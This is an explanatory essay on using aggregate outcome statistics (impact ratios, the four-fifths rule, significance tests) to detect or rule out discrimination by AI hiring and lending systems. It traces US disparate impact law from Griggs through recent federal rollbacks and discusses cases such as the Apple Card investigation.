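# What aggregate outcome statistics can reveal about misbehavior in deployed AI systems

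## How adverse impact testing works

Adverse impact testing uses totals, such as how many men and how many women applied for a job and how many of each the employer hired. An outsider can analyze these figures without knowing how any single decision was made. US courts and federal agencies have developed the procedure since the 1970s, so the question of how much totals alone can reveal about a system's conduct is older in American employment law than in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). Employers and computer scientists now apply the same arithmetic to software that screens job applicants.

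The totals are more valuable when employers use AI hiring tools, because employers can count rejections even when they can't explain them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that these tools can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

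An aggregate outcome statistic is a rate, ratio or count that summarizes many decisions or responses, such as the share of women whom a résumé screener passes or the share of a chatbot's conversations that contain a false claim. Misbehavior is conduct by a deployed system that violates its rules, the law or its users' reasonable expectations, whether or not anyone intended it. The deployer is the organization that uses the system and usually holds the outcome data; the developer may be a different firm. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on AI hiring tools, told employers that they could be liable for a tool designed by an outside vendor, even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that it would not disadvantage any group.

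### Judging a rule by its effects

The legal idea behind adverse impact testing goes back to a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until July 1965, the Duke Power Company openly kept its Black employees there in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments that employed only whites. On July 2, 1965, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect and outlawed racial discrimination in employment. From that day, new employees who wanted to work outside Labor needed satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a high school diploma. Neither requirement mentioned race. An appeals court found no discriminatory purpose behind them and let them stand.

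The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." Plaintiffs could therefore challenge a neutral hiring test by its effects, without proving that the employer intended to discriminate.

This ruling had little statistical evidence behind it by later standards. A footnote cites the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cites an earlier EEOC decision in which 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the company's two tests. None of these figures describes Duke Power's own applicants. The plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, so its own totals would have been weak evidence.

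Despite the gap, an employer could keep a requirement that had a "manifest relationship to the employment in question," but Duke Power could not show one. It had adopted the diploma requirement and the tests without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and earn promotions. In Teaching American History's edited text of the opinion, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Court also says that Congress had not meant "to guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications."

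Lawyers call the claim that grew out of *Griggs* "disparate impact." The claim rests on adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one group under a rule that does not mention the group.

### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* left open how large a gap had to be to warrant concern. Federal agencies first addressed this question in separate, inconsistent guidelines. In 1978, the EEOC and three other agencies jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which rely on two quantities. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favorable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

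Under the Guidelines (EEOC et al., 1978), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate "which is less than four-fifths" of the top group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact," and generally do not regard a higher rate that way. This is called the four-fifths rule. Smaller gaps may still count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms," or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. Larger gaps may not count if they "are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant," or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants untypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked for another employer in similar circumstances, much as the Court had done in *Griggs*.

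Employers must also keep records of impact by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer keeps none and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The agencies look first at the result of the whole hiring process, the "bottom line," and usually examine its separate stages only if that result shows an adverse impact. A résumé screen that disproportionately rejects one group can therefore go unexamined if a later interview stage offsets the disparity.

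In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) traced the 80% figure to California guidance of 1972 and found no official justification for it. According to an account they found of the drafters' meeting, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test as the first step, but thought it impractical for the state consultants who had to enforce the guidance, whereas anyone could compute a ratio. A ratio also suited a federal agency that had to choose among as many as 80,000 investigations a year. The Guidelines remain the usual starting point for this kind of analysis, although the National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them.

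### A worked table

Raghavan and Kim give the example of a firm that hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants (*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*).

| | Applied | Hired | Not hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Women | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Both | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |

The impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67, which means women were hired at two-thirds the rate of men. Since 0.67 is below 0.80, the firm fails the four-fifths rule. It would have needed to hire four more women to pass, with the men's figure unchanged.

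The ratio describes the size of the gap and carries no information about luck. Yet some gap would appear even if the firm had drawn names from a hat. To judge whether this one is larger than luck would plausibly produce, a statistician starts by supposing that sex made no difference and that everyone had the same chance. The best estimate of that common chance is the pooled rate in the bottom row, 25%. The two-proportion z-statistic then compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would open between groups of this size:

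z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who applied, and p is the pooled rate. The top of the fraction is the observed gap, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The bottom is the standard error, which measures how widely the gap would scatter around zero if the firm repeated its hiring many times and sex played no part. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.02), or about 0.061. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z = 1.63.

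A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, usually meaning less than 5% of the time. That corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Between two groups of 100, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more, favoring either sex, about 10% of the time, so the firm's result is not significant at 5%. Raghavan and Kim note that courts have also used cutoffs of 1% and 10%, and the result narrowly misses even the 10% cutoff.

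So the same table fails the four-fifths rule but does not reach statistical significance. These results are consistent because the ratio measures how far apart the rates are, while z measures how unlikely such a gap would be by chance. Raghavan and Kim imagine a second, smaller employer that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The impact ratio is still 0.67, but z falls to about 0.5. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would fail the four-fifths rule because of its hiring rate for men.

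With large numbers, the two measures can disagree in the opposite direction. If a screening tool passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably within the rule, but z is about 7, too large for luck to be a serious explanation. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC warns that smaller differences may indicate adverse impact where a procedure makes a large number of selections. The two measures agree on the guidance's own worked example, in which an algorithm scores a personality test and advances 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.50 and, by the formula above, z is about 3.1.

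The firm with 200 applicants could have a real gap even if its result is not statistically significant. The test may have had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size.

### Two or three standard deviations

The Supreme Court took up this kind of reasoning in 1977, first in a case about juries. Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted of burglary in Texas, challenged the selection of the grand jury that had indicted him. In Hidalgo County, commissioners chose prospective grand jurors largely at their discretion. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people it summoned for grand jury service over 11 years (339 of 870).

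A footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* shows the calculation. A random draw of 870 people from that population would yield about 688 Mexican-Americans on average. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count would vary between draws, is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12. The actual count fell short by 349, roughly 29 standard deviations, and the Court put the probability of such a shortfall by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. As a general guide for large samples, the Court said that a difference "greater than two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

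The *Castaneda* calculation is nearly the same as the z-statistic. Both express a gap in units of expected chance variation. Two standard deviations are close to the 5% cutoff, and three correspond to a significance level of about 0.3%. But in the worked table, the z-statistic compares two groups of applicants, while the *Castaneda* calculation compares a single count with a share of an outside population that somebody has to choose.

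The result depended almost entirely on that choice in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), where the Supreme Court applied the standard to hiring three months later. Hazelwood, a suburban district outside St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. The federal government compared this with the share of Black teachers in the city and county together, which was 15.4%. The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%.

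| Comparison group | Share of teachers who were Black | Expected Black hires among 405 | Actual hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | More than six |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | Less than two |

The hires are the same in both rows. The justices did not choose between the rows and sent the case back to the trial court with a list of questions, including how far the city's policy had drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. They added that data on the actual applicants, if available, would be very relevant.

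Justice John Paul Stevens dissented and would have ruled for the government at once. He argued that the city belonged in the comparison because a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired had been living there. He thought that even the district's preferred figure tended to support the government, and cited a law clerk's calculation that a random draw would produce a shortfall as large as 15 against an expected 23 only about 5% of the time. That 5% is consistent with "less than two" standard deviations if it counts only shortfalls. Including equally large surpluses would roughly double it. So even with the comparison group fixed, a result near the threshold can look strong or weak depending on whether the calculation includes surpluses.

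Both 1977 cases involved claims of intentional discrimination, and the statistics served as evidence of intent. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, but courts hearing such claims also ask whether chance could have produced the gap.

### What follows the number

Raghavan and Kim describe the sequence courts follow in a disparate impact case. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. If this showing is strong enough, it establishes a *prima facie* case, and the employer must then show business necessity, meaning that the practice is related to the job and consistent with the needs of the business. An employer that succeeds can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that would serve those needs as well.

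To justify a test that has an adverse impact, an employer needs evidence beyond hiring statistics. Under the Guidelines, this may be a study showing that scores predict job performance, that the test samples important parts of the work, or that it measures traits the work requires. The EEOC stressed in 2023 that a tool must evaluate skills for the particular job, and that a general measure of ability is not enough. The agency also saw algorithms as a new source of alternatives, because developing one may produce several versions that work about equally well. An employer that considered a less discriminatory version and rejected it may be liable.

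In the worked table, the ratio of 0.67 might lead an agency to open a file on the firm, while a court that insisted on 5% significance might never ask the firm for a justification. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates as in the table, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would rise above 5 and the firm would very likely have to defend its hiring test. If the firm then proved that the test picked out people who did the job well, and nobody could name an equally good alternative with a smaller gap, the test would be lawful and women would continue to be hired at two-thirds the rate of men. A significance test can make luck an implausible explanation for the gap, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the hiring test is biased or relevant to the job.

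Watkins and Chen quote the questions and answers that followed the Guidelines, in which the agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb "not intended as a legal definition." Raghavan and Kim conclude from the later case law that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Computer scientists dropped much of this nuance when they adopted the rule. Watkins and Chen describe how researchers defined a "disparate impact" metric as the ratio with a cutoff at 0.80, and how popular AI fairness toolkits then included it. A developer who runs such a toolkit gets a number named after a legal finding, even though nobody has chosen a comparison population, tested whether the difference could be due to chance, or considered the employer's reasons.

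People who agree on this arithmetic disagree about how much it can show when the selector is an AI system. Some think outcomes are the right test because they are what a system does to people, however it works inside. This view is in keeping with Burrows's defense of disparate impact law as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. Skeptics reply that unequal outcomes prove little, since groups of applicants can differ in ways that the system did not cause. Others would test single decisions by changing one feature of an application, such as the name, and checking whether the answer changes.

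## The case for judging a system by its outcomes

People who would judge an AI system by its outcomes argue first that there is little other evidence. When a human manager's decisions are disputed, lawyers can look for intent in emails, remarks and past conduct. A model that ranks applicants or prices loans has no intentions. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's complexity also makes it hard to infer what its developer or deployer intended. The essay, by three law professors and a political scientist, calls the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems.

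In their example, a lender trains a model to predict who will default and withholds race from it. The model learns that people who shop at certain retailers, use certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. These facts predict default partly because of segregation and unequal inherited wealth, so they also correlate with race. Nobody at the lender has decided to treat Black applicants worse, and an inspector would find no race variable in the model, but comparing the lender's decisions by race would still show that Black applicants fare worse.

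In *The Input Fallacy*, the law professor Talia Gillis (2022) argues that deleting suspicious inputs does not solve the problem. Gillis gives the example of a model that uses the type of phone a borrower owns. Buying a different phone would not change anyone's risk of default. Phone type helps predict default because it correlates with something else, perhaps income, and a regulator cannot reliably determine whether that something else is a protected trait. Gillis concludes that fair lending law should focus less on a model's inputs and more on its outputs.

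An independent monitor of the online lender Upstart found that its model used no proxies for race, yet approved Black applicants at lower rates. Checking for proxies alone would not have revealed this gap. According to the Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the monitor then identified changes that would narrow the gap, but Upstart refused them because the model's predictions would get worse. The monitor thought the loss "so small as to not be meaningful."

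### What an applicant can see

Companies often keep their models secret, and some models are too complex for even their developers to understand. The people affected by these models know even less about them. Mary Louis, a Black renter with a housing voucher and 16 years of perfect rent payments, lost an apartment because of a score from the screening company SafeRent. The argument that the score was discriminatory depended on facts about other voucher holders. According to the Leadership Conference, the score failed to account properly for vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent, and a disproportionate share of voucher holders are Black or Hispanic. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court decided whether the claim was right.

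A gap in the totals can also lead to other evidence. A plaintiff whose disparate impact claim survives the early stages of a lawsuit can demand internal documents, which may show that the model used race or sex. In the litigation against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, the judge dismissed a claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Investigators often need a way to compel companies to share information. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) reviewed 15 US enforcement actions and named barriers to information as one of five problems that researchers could help solve.

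Outcome statistics also remain usable when the system changes. An inspector who has studied one model must start again when the vendor replaces it, but a selection rate means the same thing for a simple formula, a neural network or a human recruiter. Burrows makes a similar point about the law. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act before machines scored résumés, but courts can still ask whether a screening device measures what the job requires. In her example, which involves no AI, the EEOC won relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it could not connect to the job. Many of them had already driven trucks successfully.

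Gillis proposes judging a system by its outcomes even before it reaches the public. A regulator would run a lender's model on a set of hypothetical borrowers, compare the prices each group would pay, and decide whether the differences amounted to discrimination. The regulator would need to be able to run the model but would not need to understand how it works.

### Who holds the view

Civil rights lawyers and former enforcement officials are the most committed defenders of judging a system by its outcomes. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of US civil rights organizations, acknowledges comments from Burrows and Jenny Yang, both former EEOC chairs. Some lawmakers have reached a similar position. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools, and several states, including California and New Jersey, have passed or proposed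 rules on testing AI systems for discriminatory outcomes.

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion does not bind courts, and disparate impact remains part of Title VII. The administration relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts. Among the opinion's critics, Burrows considers that case legally and factually distinct from employment law, while Banks and colleagues fear that the justices could extend its reasoning. An employer that measured a racial gap and then switched to a model with a smaller one might face a discrimination claim for switching. If so, the law would discourage employers from acting on the figures that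 reveal a problem.

### What lenders do with the numbers

Consumer lending has the longest record of outcome testing in practice. US lenders have been legally barred from discriminating for about 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in this work. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for vendors or other outside parties, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. They came from dozens of organizations, but none came from smaller lenders or state agencies.

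Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The team typically starts by ranking each model by risk, and it pays the closest attention to models that directly affect customers. It reviews the inputs for protected traits and obvious proxies, sometimes sorting the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, the team then calculates impact ratios and similar measures and checks whether the gaps are statistically and practically significant. Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't have customers' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

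If a gap is large enough to cause concern, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most do this by removing one input at a time and retraining, a method that several interviewees considered outdated for complex models. A few build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the original's performance.

Finding a better model does not guarantee that the lender will use it. Business executives make that decision, and they can keep the original and accept the legal risk. Some firms tolerate no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by several percent before retraining them, so they could accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. When a lender keeps a model with a disparity, its staff may write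 a memo to justify the decision to regulators.

Interviewees described other obstacles. Many lenders bar model builders from seeing data on race, and sometimes the test results, for fear of an intentional discrimination claim. One engineer said builders "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Regulators had never specified which tests to run or how much accuracy a lender should give up. Testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law also protects other traits. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data because it was unsure what it would change if it found a gap.

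Black and colleagues found that lenders did this testing mainly because government examiners inspected it, and less because they worried about private lawsuits. That makes the system vulnerable to changes of government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told its staff to stop relying on statistical evidence alone, and later removed disparate impact from its main lending rule. The interviews are good evidence that companies can routinely test commercial models by their outcomes. They are weaker evidence that the testing makes lending fairer, since the participants were describing their own work and the study did not measure how much any gap had narrowed.

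### The Apple Card investigation

Aggregate outcome statistics can clear a system of suspected misbehavior as well as reveal it. In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card called the Apple Card, and Goldman made the credit decisions. That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during marriage. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and Hansson blamed sex discrimination.

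Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his credit limit was ten times his wife's. "We have no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets," he wrote, in a post quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Within days, Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's first months. They used regression, which estimates how much of a difference between groups remains after accounting for other factors, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator found no evidence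 of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, but it criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

It also asked Goldman to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In each case the bank cited lawful factors such as credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. Many couples assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits, but their credit records differed. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

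Finding out whether women usually fared worse than comparable men required aggregate data, because the complaints alone could not show it. Millions of people applied for the card, so some couples would have received very different limits under almost any scoring rule. The regulator had data on nearly 400,000 applicants, so it is also unlikely to have missed a substantial gap because of too small a sample.

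Yet the analysis was narrow, and readers cannot fully check its result. The published report does not list the characteristics the regression controlled for, give average limits for men and women, or explain how the regulator knew each applicant's sex. Gillis notes that the choice of characteristics can determine whether a test finds an impermissible disparity, because any difference they explain no longer counts as discrimination.

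The characteristics may also reflect earlier unfairness. A woman whose husband alone is named on their mortgage earns no credit history from it, even if she pays half. Comparing her with a man whose credit file is equally thin ignores that disadvantage. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful credit scoring "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality."

A third limitation is mathematical. If a model sets prices from inputs that do not include sex, two people with identical inputs will always get the same price, so a regression that accounts for every input must find that sex makes no difference. The model could still systematically overestimate women's risk.

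Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found this kind of error at another company, an unnamed online lending platform. They used an outcome test, which compares the outcomes of the people selected from each group rather than how often each group is selected. If the platform had priced risk accurately, its loans to men and women should have been about equally profitable. Across 79,251 loans from 2019, those to women returned 9.1% a year and those to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than those to other racial groups, so the platform's errors appear to have favored Black borrowers.

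The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same inputs. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The researchers also had to infer sex from first names, which adds some error.

The New York regulator's Apple Card investigation is good evidence that Goldman did not hold women to a stricter standard than men with the same credit record. It leaves open whether those records, or the model's use of them, understated how reliably women repay. The regulator did not report how men's and women's repayment compared, or whether Goldman's model predicted default equally well for both sexes. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, think enforcement agencies generally neglect that second question.

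### Outcome statistics as a screen

Few defenders of outcome statistics think a gap should settle a case by itself. Gillis writes that raw disparities "are rarely of interest in and of themselves," and Banks and colleagues concede that racial gaps can persist, or even grow, as models become more accurate. Their position is compatible with the more modest claim that outcome statistics work as a screen. An investigator can use them to decide where to look, then use other evidence to determine whether anything is wrong.

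Lawyers who advise employers can accept this version too. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) recommends that companies keep monitoring their hiring outcomes even if the federal guidelines disappear. A company that spots a gap early can check whether the practice behind it is job-related and look for alternatives before anyone sues. The Office of Legal Counsel also allows statistics, but only for detecting intentional discrimination. That would be a very limited screen for AI systems, since a model can produce a large gap that no one intended.

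If a screen raises a false alarm, the investigation that follows is expensive and finds nothing, but the mistake can be corrected. A miss is harder to correct because it tends to end the inquiry. The "bottom line" approach of the 1978 Guidelines can end an inquiry in this way. At the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, a regression that included every input would have given the lender a clean result on sex.

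A useful screen must draw on enough decisions to distinguish a real gap from chance, and it must compare groups in a way that neither creates a gap nor hides one. The data must include people the system turned down. Someone with the authority to investigate must also act on the result, which did not always happen at the lenders in the interview study. Even then, an investigator would need to know how often the screen flags harmful systems and how often it flags harmless ones.

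## The case that unequal outcomes prove little

Critics of disparate impact law think a test based on outcomes raises false alarms nearly all the time. People from different groups often go to different schools, live in different places and want different jobs, so the groups applying for almost any position differ before an employer or its software has assessed them. Suppose a résumé screener passes only licensed electricians. If a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men hold a license, the screener will pass women at a lower rate even if it reads every résumé correctly. A warehouse on the edge of a city will get most of its applications from people who live nearby, however it chooses among them.

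In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called it "completely unrealistic" to assume that unlawful discrimination is the only reason people aren't distributed across jobs as they would be by chance. She thought it equally unrealistic to expect employers to find and explain the "myriad of innocent causes" behind an imbalance in their workforce.

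The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, issued by the US consumer protection agency in August 2026, argues that almost any policy affects different groups differently. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any race, color, religion, sex or national origin group. As of 2020, Heriot had not had to pay.

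If Heriot is right, the mere existence of a gap is almost no evidence of a faulty rule, because a gap is evidence only if faulty rules produce gaps more often than sound rules do. But Heriot's challenge covers every religion and national origin, and a gap of any size counts. Regulators usually look for gaps that are large and hard to attribute to chance. The challenge does not show how often sound rules produce gaps like those.

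Critics also argue that liability for unequal outcomes can push employers toward quotas. Explaining every imbalance is expensive and losing a lawsuit can be ruinous, so the safest course may be to hire in whatever proportions will avoid a suit. O'Connor predicted that a prudent employer would describe such a program in euphemisms but "will be equally careful to ensure that the quotas are met." An AI developer could do this more easily than a personnel office, by moving a cutoff or retraining a model until all groups pass at similar rates.

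*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion of June 9 from the Office of Legal Counsel, uses the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as its leading example. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates outperformed the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion. The Court ruled that throwing out the results was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

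### How the courts limited statistical claims

Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time her employer chose a white applicant. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion. It relied on supervisors' judgment, and the supervisors involved were all white. The lower courts treated her complaint only as a claim of intentional discrimination. In *Watson*, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact analysis also applies to subjective judgments. Otherwise, an employer could have avoided this analysis, established in *Griggs*, by adding a brief interview to its aptitude test. By the same reasoning, an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter glance over an algorithm's ranking.

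O'Connor and three other justices wanted safeguards on this extension. In their view, a plaintiff had to identify the specific practice behind a gap and offer statistics strong enough to show that the practice had caused it. Employers could challenge those statistics for small or incomplete data, poor technique, or a comparison pool that included people without the minimum qualifications. The four justices declined to set a numerical threshold, either as a ratio or in standard deviations. They also thought an employer should only have to produce evidence of a business reason, while the plaintiff should still have to persuade the court.

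Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two others, disagreed about that burden. When a plaintiff alleges intentional discrimination, statistics are indirect evidence of a motive. In a disparate impact case, Blackmun argued, the numbers establish the harmful effect directly, so the employer must prove that it is justified. On this view, the plaintiff is not trying to prove a motive, so it does not matter that a gap proves little about one.

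O'Connor's position won a majority the next year in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon company. An appeals court had found a prima facie case just because the company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers were mostly white. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court rejected this approach because many employers could then protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas. The comparison also didn't account for how many of the cannery workers were qualified for the other jobs or wanted them. The Court required proof that a specific practice had caused the gap and left the burden of persuasion on the workers throughout.

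In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII and reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion, so the employer must now prove business necessity. Plaintiffs must still identify a particular practice, unless the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis," in which case they can challenge the process as a whole. This exception could matter for a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score.

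The Supreme Court returned to causation in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*, a Texas housing case. It allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality," so a claim fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused the disparity. The Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create." The FTC cites Justice Samuel Alito's warning, in dissent, that a state agency could face a lawsuit whichever way it divided housing credits between richer and poorer areas. Justice Clarence Thomas, also dissenting, accused defenders of disparate impact of assuming that an institution creates its disparities, when they may be "a reflection of disparities that exist outside of it."

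The number of claims this requirement excludes depends on what counts as a cause. Duke Power's diploma rule caused Black applicants' disadvantage in the sense that dropping the rule would have removed it. But the racial difference in schooling existed before anyone applied to the company. If courts counted only disparities that begin with the employer, the plaintiffs in *Griggs* would probably have lost.

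### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to deprioritize its enforcement. In response to a February 2026 request from EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them.

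Its lawyers start from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. They argue that disparate impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the government cannot pressure private companies into discrimination it could not lawfully practice itself. They apply the rule that a law should be read to avoid constitutional problems if its text fairly allows, and they do not declare the statute void.

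The Office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." A plaintiff would not need an admission of intent, but the unequal results would have to support an inference about motive. *Griggs* is a problem for this reading because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of it, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

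Under the Office's standard, an employer could establish business necessity just by showing that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related, although Duke Power lost in *Griggs* because it could not show that its diploma requirement was related to the job. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability, so almost any model a vendor had trained on data about past employees would pass.

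To prove causation, the plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself produced the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The complaint would need to allege plausible facts to this effect before the plaintiff could demand internal documents. That would be difficult for a rejected applicant who knows only that some software scored the application.

The plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative practice would reduce the gap and work equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable," the employer would win. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses a fairer option with no drawbacks may well want the unequal result. That inference is sensible for a manager who knows of the option, but weaker for a deployer that never tested a second version of its model. A hiring company in Upstart's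 position, with a fairer but slightly less accurate model available, would probably win.

The Office adds the words "equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the statute, which does not contain them, and relies partly on *Wards Cove* for that standard. But the 1991 Act requires courts to judge alternatives under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*.

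The Office calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional mainly because they require an employer that finds an adverse impact to validate its selection procedure. The Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office considers this far more than the statute demands and thinks it encourages employers to avoid the expense by adjusting their hiring by race. It adds that an employer often cannot know whether it needs a study until it has analyzed its results by group, so employers must consider race when evaluating nearly every practice. It also condemns the EEOC's separate guidelines on affirmative action, which allowed race-conscious "goals and timetables" in response to an adverse impact.

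### The federal withdrawal

Federal agencies had begun to abandon disparate impact before the opinion. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it from its lending rule in April 2026. After the opinion, the EEOC voted on June 30 to rescind its affirmative action guidance.

On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates hiring for the federal civil service, issued an interim rule that deletes references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal personnel regulations. Agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection methods. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the law firm NT Lakis saw little immediate effect on private employers, because the EEOC's own version of the Guidelines remained valid.

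The FTC announced on August 7 that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The vote was 2–0. The FTC also agreed to modify obligations from three earlier discrimination cases against car dealers. It will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

The FTC dropped a discrimination count from its complaint against the dealership group Asbury Automotive. The commissioners explained that they lacked evidence of intentional discrimination. Without it, they could have pursued the count only as a disparate impact claim, which an executive order discouraged.

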